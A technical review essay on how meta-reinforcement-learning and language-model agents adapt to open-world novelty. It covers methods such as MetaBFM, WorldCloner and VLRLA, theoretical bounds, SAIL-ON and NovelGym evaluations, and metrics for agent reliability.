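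After five empty looks on each side, the robot's observations have a probability of only 0.03% under either hypothesis. A person would probably start to doubt that the goal was on either side. Bayes' rule alone can't lead to that doubt, because it only compares the hypotheses the robot started with. The robot would need a separate check for observations that are too unlikely under all of them.

The designers could instead reserve a small probability for "behind". The table shows what happens if they give it 1% and split the rest between left and right.

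| Empty looks on each side | Probability of "behind", starting from 0 | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 56% |
| 4 | 0% | 86% |

This reduces performance only slightly on ordinary days, but someone has to think of "behind" in advance. If the designers spread the 1% over a hundred other places, the robot will soon conclude that the goal is in one of them, but it will still have to search them.

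Training a meta-learning agent only on goals to its left or right gives it no reason to learn a useful response to a goal behind it, even though its neural network doesn't explicitly assign that goal zero probability. Whatever the agent does there is accidental, though accidental responses sometimes work. A car somewhat heavier than any in training may just need a slightly larger version of a correction the agent already makes, which could be why SPARC does well outside its training range. Reaching a goal behind the agent requires turning around, which is a different behavior from turning left or right to look.

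### Rewards that training did not include

The MetaBFM agent, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* introduces, is partly a remedy for this problem. In addition to ordinary meta-RL, it learns without rewards. It learns a list of features of each state, $\phi(s)$, and a policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s)\approx\phi(s)^{\top}z$$

On a new task, the agent estimates the weights $z$ from the rewards it receives and then follows the policy for those weights. A goal in an unfamiliar place corresponds to an unfamiliar $z$. Because the agent's prior gives some probability to every combination of weights, the rewards can make that $z$ more likely.

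At test time, a user chooses between the agent's *reward-following mode*, which works like ordinary meta-RL, and its *reward-inference mode*, which uses the estimated weights.

In one experiment, much like the example of the goal behind the robot, a point moves in a plane towards a hidden goal on a circle while a hidden wind pushes it. The training goals covered three quarters of the circle, leaving out the upper left. An ordinary meta-RL agent did badly when the goal was in the missing quarter, even though the reward rises as the point gets closer to the goal. MetaBFM did much better in reward-inference mode and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained with only three per task.

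This test is hard to place among the three cases. No training goals were in the top-left quarter, but some were elsewhere on the left and others elsewhere at the top, so each coordinate of a test goal, taken separately, is within the training range.

A second experiment tested new objectives for a simulated walker. Training used 10,000 variations of the walker's body but only the reward for walking forward. The test used new bodies from the same distribution and rewards for other behaviours, including walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch. The ordinary meta-RL agent failed to follow these three rewards. In reward-inference mode, MetaBFM kept improving well beyond the two episodes per task it had in training.

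The same mode was noticeably weaker on the original walking task, where the reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-RL. Choosing a mode therefore means choosing between better performance on familiar rewards and some ability to learn new ones. The paper acknowledges this and suggests making the choice with validation tasks or with a rule applied during deployment. Validation tasks help only if they resemble the change the agent eventually encounters.

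In Meta-World, the agent also learned to move the robot's gripper to a hidden target in all 50 environments, although it hadn't trained on that reward. But all the targets were near positions the gripper had reached while exploring, so the agent didn't have to learn a new movement. The result comes from a single training run. On Meta-World's five held-out task families, where reward inference had brought almost no success, reward-following mode failed too. MetaBFM can learn a new objective for behaviour it has already explored, which is useful but much narrower than learning a new kind of task.

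### What theory can guarantee

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives an upper limit on how much worse an agent may do in deployment than in training. Let $P$ be the distribution of training tasks, $Q$ the distribution of deployment tasks and $n$ the number of training tasks. The gap is the average return on the training tasks minus the expected return in deployment, and it satisfies

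$$\text{gap}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_{i}I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right)$$

- $D(P\|Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the two task distributions differ.
- $I(\theta;M_{1:n})$ is the information that the meta-trained parameters $\theta$ contain about which training tasks $M_1,\dots,M_n$ came up.
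- $I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)$ is the information that the adapted policy $\phi_i$ contains about its own task.

Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is about $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the bracket exceeds 1, the limit is larger than any gap that could occur, so it guarantees nothing.

Suppose 10% of deployment tasks are of a kind that never appears in training and the other 90% follow the training distribution. Then $D(P\|Q)=-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$, and the first term alone allows a loss of 46% of the highest possible return. A direct argument gives a tighter limit of 10%, because only a tenth of the tasks are new and the agent can at worst fail all of them. If every deployment task is new, $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite. The bound therefore assumes that the deployment tasks still include the training tasks, and a numerical guarantee requires the proportions, which nobody knows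 in an open world.

Another difficulty is that the last term can exceed 1 even when an agent adapts correctly. Suppose an agent meets two equally likely tasks and learns the correct policy for each, so that the task can be identified from its policy. The policy then carries $\ln 2$ nats of information about the task, and the term is $\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 1.18$. An agent must make its policy depend on the task to adapt, so the formula is more useful for showing where errors come from than for certifying a particular agent.

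Liu also divides the mismatch into differences in the starting state, the dynamics and the reward. This could help a developer identify which kind of change matters most. But the reward divergence becomes infinite if a deterministic reward changes in even one state, even if the agent never visits that state.

Liu avoids infinite terms by deriving another bound for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and are deployed on a subset of them. For example, a robot might train in every type of kitchen and then work only in small ones. The bound implies that adding training tasks unrelated to the target may not help. It assumes that every deployment task belongs to the training set, so it doesn't apply to the sliding door.

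Results on the number of training tasks have a similar limitation. The middle term falls as $n$ grows, and quadrupling the number of tasks halves it if the information in $\theta$ stays the same. The mismatch term doesn't fall, because drawing more tasks from the training distribution doesn't bring that distribution closer to the test distribution. Liu describes earlier work by Rimon and colleagues and by Tamar and colleagues, both from 2022, as covering only tests drawn from the training distribution, an assumption that a novelty breaks.

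Experiments suggest that the variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in a grid whose layout and rewards were hidden. The researchers varied the number of training layouts and training rewards separately. An ordinary meta-RL agent did about as well on new tasks as on its training tasks only after training on many layouts and many rewards.

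Another approach treats the training distribution as the agent's prior and asks how much a wrong prior costs. According to Liu, Simchowitz and colleagues did this in 2021 using the *total variation distance* between the assumed prior and the true one. This distance, $\varepsilon$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tasks. In the simplest case, with one fixed agent whose return always lies between 0 and $R$, the two average returns can differ by at most

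$$\varepsilon R$$

Suppose the robot that trained with goals to its left and right is deployed where the goal is behind it on 10% of days. Then $\varepsilon=0.1$, and its average return falls by at most 10% of the maximum. This is reassuring if only the average matters, but the robot may still fail completely on all of those days. If the goal is always behind it, $\varepsilon=1$ and the limit allows it to lose its entire return. The argument helps only if the distance between the priors is known to be small, and in an open world that distance can't be known in advance.

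### Training for a shifted task distribution

Instead of hoping that deployment will resemble training, developers can train for a range of possible differences. In 2022, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, described how a robot learns to find goals in one area quickly but searches badly when the area gets only slightly larger. Their method trains a policy $\pi$ for the worst task distribution within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

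$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{q:\,D(p_{\text{train}}\|q)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,T)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a shifted task distribution and $T$ is a task drawn from it. Under this measure of distance, $q$ can place up to $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ of its probability on tasks outside the original distribution, which is about 10% for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 63% for $\epsilon=1$. Training only on the hardest tasks in the original distribution would not add any new tasks.

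An agent trained with a large $\epsilon$ is robust but may adapt slowly, even on ordinary tasks. An agent trained with a small $\epsilon$ adapts quickly but handles larger shifts poorly. Ajay and colleagues therefore train several policies with different values of $\epsilon$. In deployment, the system estimates the size of the shift, picks a policy to match, and lets that policy adapt to each task. They report that this works in simulated robotics under a wide range of shifts.

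The method assumes that the shift stays within a fixed range, and it generates shifted tasks with a model learned from the training tasks. Such a model can plausibly generate a task with a more distant goal, but there is no reason to expect it to generate one with a sliding door. The worst case in the formula is therefore only the worst of the changes the model can represent.

More recent methods reduce the drawbacks of robustness by having one policy infer its circumstances instead of choosing among several policies. SPARC does this for cars, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* measures the benefit on a simulated humanoid that copies recorded human movements. The table shows the average error in the humanoid's joint positions, so lower is better.

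| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar wind and gravity |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, and the agent infers the conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Varied training reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions by 22% but raised it by 13% in familiar ones. The agent had learned a compromise between conditions it couldn't tell apart, and sometimes moved as though there were a wind when there was none. When it also learned to infer the conditions, the increase in error in familiar conditions shrank to about 4%, and the error in unfamiliar ones fell slightly further. Adaptation can thus recover most of the accuracy that varied training loses in familiar conditions, at least when the changes are stronger or weaker versions of those in training.

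## What does an open world add that a benchmark leaves out?

Even tasks an agent has never practised can be much easier in a meta-RL benchmark than in an open world. The agent usually knows when a new task begins, can start again after a failure, receives a reward while it adapts, and keeps the same kinds of observations and actions. The task also stays the same while the agent works on it. Researchers have removed each of these advantages in experiments, but most tests keep several of the others.

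### Removing the conveniences

An agent in an open world may not get the signal that a benchmark gives when a new task begins. *When Successful Strategies Fail* changed the software around command-line tasks, for example by making a folder read-only, without telling the language-model agents. On one set of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the instructions described the change, the agents recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss. A benchmark's signal would probably help less than this description did, because it indicates only that the task is new.

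In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a small maze where the shortest route crossed harmless lava, then made the lava deadly. The three agents they compared needed between one and two million more steps to settle on the longer route. A new episode began whenever an agent died, but a robot that wrecks itself on its first attempt can't try again.

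In someone's home, a person or another system would have to provide the reward that a robot learns from. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) told a robot arm to put a power adapter "into the plate" when there was a green plate and a yellow one on the table. Only one was correct, and the robot could find out which only from a reward of 1 or 0 after each attempt. Its success rate rose once it had this feedback.

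In an open world, an agent may need new observations and actions, which a benchmark usually keeps fixed. In one *NovelGym* task, an agent gathers materials in a grid world and crafts a pogo stick. It has 28 actions and a distance sensor with eight readings for each kind of object. *NovelGym* then adds a chest that contains all the ingredients, so the agent needs more sensor readings and a new action for approaching the chest. NovelGym's software enlarges the network automatically and keeps the old weights. Vintix II had no such mechanism, so it couldn't attempt one of its two-handed tasks.

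In an open world, the task can change while a model is still learning it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a series of decisions in settings such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one of the relevant ones, and the effect of another reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, but the weakest models gained less than one point because they had hardly learned the first rule either.

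### Detecting, characterising and responding

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's response to novelty into three parts. Suppose a robot's key stops opening a door. The robot has to *detect* that something has changed, then *characterise* the change, for example by working out that the lock is different and the door isn't just jammed, and finally *accommodate* it, perhaps by looking for another key. A robot that always tries every key would get through the door without detecting or characterising the change.

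NovelGym's five metrics measure only how a change in the environment affects performance. Suppose a robot fetches cups from a cupboard with a hinged door. It succeeds 95% of the time and takes an average of 40 steps per cup. Someone replaces the door with a sliding one, and the success rate drops to 20%. After 60,000 steps of practice, the success rate levels off at 90%, with an average of 55 steps per cup.

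| Metric | Definition | Invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-novelty performance | success rate after the original training has levelled off | 0.95 |
| Novelty impact | that rate minus the success rate just after the change | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Time to adapt | experience needed before performance levels off again | 60,000 steps |
| Performance after adaptation | success rate at that point | 0.90 |
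| Change in efficiency | average time per task before the change minus the time after adaptation | 40 − 55 = −15 steps |

By this definition, a negative change in efficiency means the agent has become slower. NovelGym's published results seem to use the opposite sign, because lower values count as better there and the value is negative when the agent finishes sooner.

The experiments compared two kinds of agent, each in two versions. The *hybrid* agents follow a plan and use reinforcement learning only when an action fails, to reach a state from which they can continue planning. The *transfer* agents start from their old network weights and relearn the whole task. When a fence appeared around the trees, the hybrid agents adapted in 66,000 to 69,000 steps and the transfer agents in 702,000 to 854,000. But the hybrid agents' solutions were less efficient, taking more than 160 extra steps, compared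 with 73 to 91 for the transfer agents.

When the crafting table caught fire, NovelGym's hybrid agents needed more than 250,000 steps to adapt, while the simpler transfer agent needed 127,000. This contradicts the paper's claim that the hybrid agents adapted faster to every novelty. The hybrid agents also ignored the helpful chest, because none of their planned actions had failed. Even the fastest agents needed far more practice than most physical robots could get, as the paper acknowledges.

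### NovGrid and WorldCloner

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) sorted novelties by their effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes it longer, a *shortcut* makes it shorter, and a *delta* changes it without changing its length. They tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a delta in which a different key began to open the door. PPO simply continued training, and its reward took about 300,000 steps to level off again, at a lower level than before.

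WorldCloner, the agent that Balloch, Peng and colleagues introduced the following year, keeps symbolic rules that predict what each action will do, such as that using the yellow key at the door unlocks it. If the same rule fails twice in a row, the agent treats this as a novelty. It can correct a rule after a single observation, then practise in an imagined version of the changed world as well as in the real one. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs. DreamerV2, the third agent, uses a neural network to model the world and trains its policy only on imagined experience.

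| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner could learn from one failure that the yellow key no longer worked, but it then needed nearly a million steps to learn what to do instead. Correcting a model of the world evidently takes much less experience than finding a new policy. WorldCloner's clearest advantage over DreamerV2 was its far smaller number of policy updates, 1.6 million against 382 million when the key changed.

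DreamerV2 never discovered that the lava had become safe, even after 2.5 million steps. Its old route still worked, so it had no reason to step on the lava, and its model kept predicting that doing so would be fatal. Balloch and colleagues conclude that agents need better ways to explore for changes. An agent that reacts only to failure will miss improvements, as NovelGym's hybrid agents did with the chest. But exploring is also risky, because an agent that stepped on the lava to test it would die if the lava were still deadly.

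### What SAIL-ON found

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, tried to keep the novelties secret from the agents' developers. Holder and colleagues describe a "firewall" between ten teams that designed agents and six that designed the tests. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a military scenario. In chess, for example, these types would include a wider board, an opponent with a new opening strategy, and captured pieces that return later.

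Each trial starts with ordinary instances of the agent's task, such as games of Monopoly, and the evaluators later introduce a novelty without telling the agent when. A trial counts as *correctly detected* only if the agent reports the novelty after it appears and raises no false alarm before. The evaluators also count how many instances pass before detection.

To score the response, they compare the agent $\alpha$ with a standard agent $\beta$ that has no special means of handling novelty:

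$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}},\qquad \text{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}+P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

$P$ is performance before or after the novelty, NRP is *novelty reaction performance*, and PTI is *performance task improvement*. Suppose the standard agent wins 60% of games before a change and 30% after it, while the new agent wins 45% after it. The new agent's NRP is 0.75 and its PTI is 0.6. A PTI of 0.5 would mean it did no better than the standard agent.

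Both measures mix adaptation with general skill. An agent that was a stronger player from the start could have an NRP above 1 without adapting. Interpreting either number therefore requires the agent's own score before the novelty.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* lists two conditions for its perception tasks, "System Detection" and "Given Detection". The agent has to detect the novelty itself in the first and is told about it in the second, so comparing the two separates the performance lost by missing a change from the difficulty of responding to it.

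*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of its Monopoly agent. Each trial was 100 games against three standard opponents, with a novelty that began in one game and lasted for the rest. The table compares the agent's results on the hardest novelties of each type with the best result from a competing team.

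| Hidden change | Trials correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New kinds of object or action | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Changed amounts, such as rents | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Rearranged properties or colour groups | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent detected only about a third of the hard rearrangements, but won more games with them than in ordinary Monopoly. It reads many values directly from the current state of the game and recalculates the worth of each move, so it can respond to some changes without recognising them as novel. New kinds of object or action fitted its formula for valuing moves less well. The agent detected these at twice the rate of the best competitor, but won only 28.9% of games with them, not much above the 25% expected if all four players were equal.

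Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that good performance after a novelty doesn't directly depend on detecting it accurately. The teams' methods for characterising novelty didn't significantly improve adaptation either. Some agents succeeded because their approach never relied on whatever had changed. These results are encouraging for robust design, but they may hold mainly in games, where an agent can keep playing with little risk.

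Detecting novelty matters more when an agent can abort its task. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for detecting the novelty and understanding it just well enough to justify aborting. None of NovelGym's metrics would reward that decision, because a success rate counts an aborted task as a failure.

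*NovPhy* (2023) changes the physics of a game like Angry Birds and measures adaptation by the area under the success curve. Holder and colleagues report that people did better than the AI agents tested on it.

### Tests of language-model agents

The 2026 tests involve agents with much broader knowledge but show a similar gap between noticing a change and dealing with it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* creates each novelty from a task that GPT-5.5 has already solved. A language model looks for an assumption that the solution relied on, then changes the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. The researchers keep the new task only if the old solution fails and GPT-5.5 can still solve the task at least once.

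Skill at the original tasks was a poor guide to adaptation. On the same set of tasks as before, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the novelty about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker agents more often retried an approach that had already failed. A GPT-5.5-based judge labelled these stages, so their percentages are less certain than the success rates.

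In AdaExploreBench, models can try out their own cases before making the decisions that count. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest score, 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tested the most cases, an average of 113 compared with Gemini's 88, but scored only 52.9. A model's ability to identify what had changed in the rule predicted its score better than how much it explored. Even Gemini scored only 63.7% on identifying the changes.

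Wang and colleagues delete each completed decision from the model's record by default, leaving only the score it earned. Leaving the decisions in raised the average score by 9.4 points, more than keeping the rule fixed did. An agent with an ordinary memory would have this information, so the default scores probably understate how well the same models would adapt in use. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or the other models that lead ARC-AGI-3, and those may do considerably better.

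### Robots that adapt while moving

*Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) describes an early example on a physical robot, a small six-legged machine that adapts within milliseconds, without waiting for an episode to end. A neural network predicts how the robot will move after each action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose the next one. If the robot drifts left when the network predicted a straight line, the error contains information about what has changed, which the robot can use to adapt without a reward.

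In meta-training, the researchers take a run of consecutive steps from the robot's experience. They update the network's weights $\theta$ on the first $M$ steps, then measure how well the updated weights $\theta'$ predict the next $K$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{next }K\text{ steps};\theta')\big],\qquad \theta'=\text{update}(\theta,\text{last }M\text{ steps})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. The method resembles MAML, except that the network learns to predict the robot's movements better rather than to earn more reward. It assumes that anything might have changed at any step, so it needs no signal that a new task has begun.

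The team meta-trained the real robot on various terrains, then tested it with a missing leg, on slippery slopes, with loads to pull and with errors in its position estimate. It stayed on course better than a robot with a fixed model or one that adapted from a model without meta-training. In simulation, a four-legged robot also coped when a leg failed partway through a run, although that particular leg had never failed in training.

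This approach has two limits. The robot can use prediction errors to detect a change in how it moves, but not to learn that its owner now wants the adapter on the yellow plate. It also starts each adaptation from the same meta-trained weights, so, as Nagabandi and Clavera point out, it does no better on its hundredth encounter with a slope than on its first.

### VLRLA

VLRLA applies in-context adaptation to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Shi and colleagues add a memory module to an existing model of this type, π0.5, without changing the model's weights. They train the module on records of another learner's progress, from early failures to later successes, so that it learns to continue the improvement. When the robot is in use, only the module's memory of past actions and rewards changes.

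The main simulated test used 12 tasks for a two-armed robot, six for training and six held out, with 128 randomised versions of each. The table compares VLRLA with π0.5 and two alternatives. GRPO improves π0.5 by updating its weights with reinforcement learning, and RoboTTT is another method that adapts from recent experience.

| Method | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | VLRLA's lead on unseen tasks |
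|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (base model) | 48.6% | 53.3% | 7.3 points |
| RoboTTT | 57.8% | 58.6% | 2.0 points |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 60.8% | −0.2 points |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% | – |

VLRLA improved on its base model, π0.5, in all six unseen tasks, which is fairly convincing evidence of a gain. Its two-point lead over RoboTTT is unconvincing because chance could easily produce a difference that size with this many attempts. Shi and colleagues had to write their own version of RoboTTT, and gave it no rewards. They attribute its lower score to the missing rewards, but a flaw in their version could also have lowered the score. VLRLA nearly tied with GRPO, which is still useful because VLRLA needs no weight updates while the robot is working.

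Some of the unseen tasks were also close to the training tasks. For example, one unseen task was placing an object to the right of another, and training had included placing it to the left. The result is therefore stronger evidence of adaptation to related manipulation tasks than to an unforeseen kind of change.

The tests on a real arm were much smaller. The robot had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate. All of these objects had appeared in training. Over 45 runs, the base model succeeded 21 times. VLRLA succeeded 19 times in its first episode and 28 times in its fourth, after it had built up some experience. Shi and colleagues report that it also beat the base model over 25 runs with a red pepper and a metal pot, neither of which it had trained on. They didn't compare it with GRPO or RoboTTT on the real arm.

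The fruit results may partly reflect how the team built the training records. Each record began with an episode by the unaided robot, and human control increased with each episode until a person controlled the last one almost entirely. The module could therefore have learned that fourth episodes should look expert, whatever happened in the first three. The two-plate test, with 44 runs, is better evidence of learning from experience because the robot can't reliably choose the correct plate without using the reward.

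VLRLA still depends on most of a benchmark's conveniences. It receives a reward and a marker at the end of each episode, gets another attempt after a failure, and works with the same cameras and controls throughout. Nagabandi and Clavera's older robot needed fewer of these, but it could adapt only to changes in how it moved.

### Would a broad enough simulator solve the problem?

One objection is that an open world differs from a benchmark only in containing cases that nobody has generated yet. Sliding doors are no longer novel once training includes them, so a simulator that varied doors, tools and rules widely enough might leave nothing novel in deployment.

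*When Successful Strategies Fail* gives this argument some support. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When the researchers replaced half the training tasks with changed versions, success on held-out changed tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on unchanged ones, so training on some changed tasks evidently helps with others. But a gap of 28.6 points between unchanged and changed tasks remained, and on a separate, harder set of changed tasks the success rate rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%.

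People still choose what a simulator can vary. Using a language model to look for hidden assumptions produces changes that a person might not have listed, but the same procedure generated both the training and the test changes. The procedure also discarded any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame. The test changes were therefore new examples from the same source as the training changes, much like new friction levels for the walking robot.

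Holder and colleagues argue that true open-world tasks are those "we have not yet considered", even in simulation. SAIL-ON's firewall partly addresses this by keeping the specific changes secret from an agent's designers, so they can't prepare for them. But someone still has to think of the changes, and the secrecy makes it harder for outside reviewers to verify the results. A broad simulator is still worth building because it lets agents practise on the changes its designers can foresee. A high score is evidence that an agent can handle the kinds of change the simulator generates, but much weaker evidence that it can handle others.

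## What does reliability mean for an agent that adapts?

Two agents can have the same average score on the same tasks and still fail in different ways. Suppose agents C and D both succeed in 90% of their attempts. C succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while D always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and fails every time on the tenth.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how repeatable an agent's results are with a score called *outcome consistency*:

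$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of successful attempts at the first task, and so on. A task that the agent always completes or always fails adds 1 to the sum, and a task that it completes half the time adds nothing. The table compares C and D on this and other measures, assuming that attempts are independent and neither agent learns from them.

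| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Average success on the worst 10% of tasks | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chance of succeeding in all of five attempts at a random task | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

No single number can show which agent is more reliable. If D's owner knows which tasks it fails, a person can do those and leave the rest to D. If nobody knows, a household may buy D only to find that it doesn't work in their kitchen. C suits work where a failure is harmless and easy to notice, because a second attempt usually succeeds. Outcome consistency also doesn't measure whether an agent succeeds, so one that fails every task every time scores 1.00.

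### What a reliability claim has to specify

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to language-model agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't always clear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of the agent, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore offer their metrics as working measurements, not as a new definition.

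In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) stay closer to the engineering tradition. They require a reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an *operating envelope* (the users, inputs, tools and conditions it covers) and documented evidence. "The robot is 95% reliable" doesn't meet these requirements. A better claim would be that, in kitchens of the types tested and after three practice episodes, the robot fetches the right cup without breaking anything in 95% of episodes.

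Pan and colleagues add that the evidence holds only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, but an adaptive agent is meant to change. They propose treating each self-update that a system retains as a new version that its owners must retest. Taken literally, this would be impossible for an agent that changes its behaviour at every step. But RL² clears its memory when a new task begins, and MAML returns to its starting weights, so a tester can assess the whole adaptation procedure from that fixed starting point. An agent that carries its memory from one kitchen to the next has no such starting point, and test results become less informative as its memory grows.

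### Variation over time, training runs and episodes

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, look at where an agent's results vary, and measure both dispersion and risk in each place. *Dispersion* is the width of the middle of the distribution, measured by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *Risk* concerns the bad end, measured by the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

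$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X\le q_{\alpha}(X)\big]$$

where $q_\alpha(X)$ is the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the results fall. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is the average of the worst 10%.

| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one training run | interquartile range of the changes in score, in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes in score; CVaR of the drawdown |
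| Between training runs | interquartile range of the smoothed scores | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between episodes of a fixed policy | interquartile range of the scores | CVaR of the scores |

Chan and colleagues measure reliability within a training run using changes in score, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. The *drawdown* is how far the score has fallen below its best so far. An agent that scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in successive evaluations never loses more than 0.1 from one evaluation to the next, but ends with a drawdown of 0.3.

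They applied these measures to five algorithms for controlling simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm in each environment. SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. After training, both ranked rather poorly for reliability. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, yet IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These rankings don't show how large the differences were, and the Atari data had only five training runs per game, but they are still good evidence that a high typical score doesn't guarantee reliability. Researchers continue to use the measures. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) applied several of them to agents that defend computer networks, with 25 training runs and 1,000 evaluation episodes.

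### When the policy does not stay fixed

The last row of the table assumes that episodes differ only by chance, but an adapting agent's episodes also differ because it is learning. In the earlier five-episode example, the faster learner's scores rose from 0.10 to 0.80 and the slower learner's from 0.50 to 0.63. The interquartile range over the five episodes is 0.35 for the faster learner and 0.07 for the slower one, so the faster learner looks five times less reliable by this measure.

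Outcome consistency has the same problem. Suppose an agent fails twice, works out the task and then succeeds three times. Its success rate is 0.6 and its consistency is $(2\times0.6-1)^2=0.04$. An agent whose three successes are scattered randomly across the five attempts gets the same score.

To measure reliability, a tester should repeat the whole session, meaning all the episodes an agent spends on one task. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg et al., 2023) notes that episodes within a session are not independent, because the agent remembers earlier ones. The tester should therefore wipe the agent's memory before each repeat, then compare first episodes with first episodes and fifth with fifth. If the agent will keep its memory between tasks when in use, the tester should instead repeat the whole sequence of tasks, preferably in several different orders.

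The measures for training runs can be applied to the adaptation curve. A large drawdown there means the agent has lost some of what it learned about the task. A sliding window is less useful, since an adaptation curve may have only five points.

The tester also has to separate three sources of variation: the meta-training run, the task and the session. If results vary mainly between meta-training runs, the developer can train several agents and keep the best. But if they vary mainly between sessions on the same task, even the best agent will sometimes fail to learn a task it learned in an earlier session.

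### Four dimensions of reliability

Chan and colleagues measure how rewards vary. Rabanser and colleagues ask broader questions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They use twelve metrics to cover four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. It is the average of outcome consistency, the similarity of the agent's actions from run to run, and the stability of its costs.
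- *Robustness* is whether performance survives changed conditions. It averages three ratios of the form $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}/\text{Acc}_0,\,1)$, where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the usual success rate and $\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is the rate when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail. It is $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the agent's stated probability of success and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
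- *Safety* is how much harm the agent does. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

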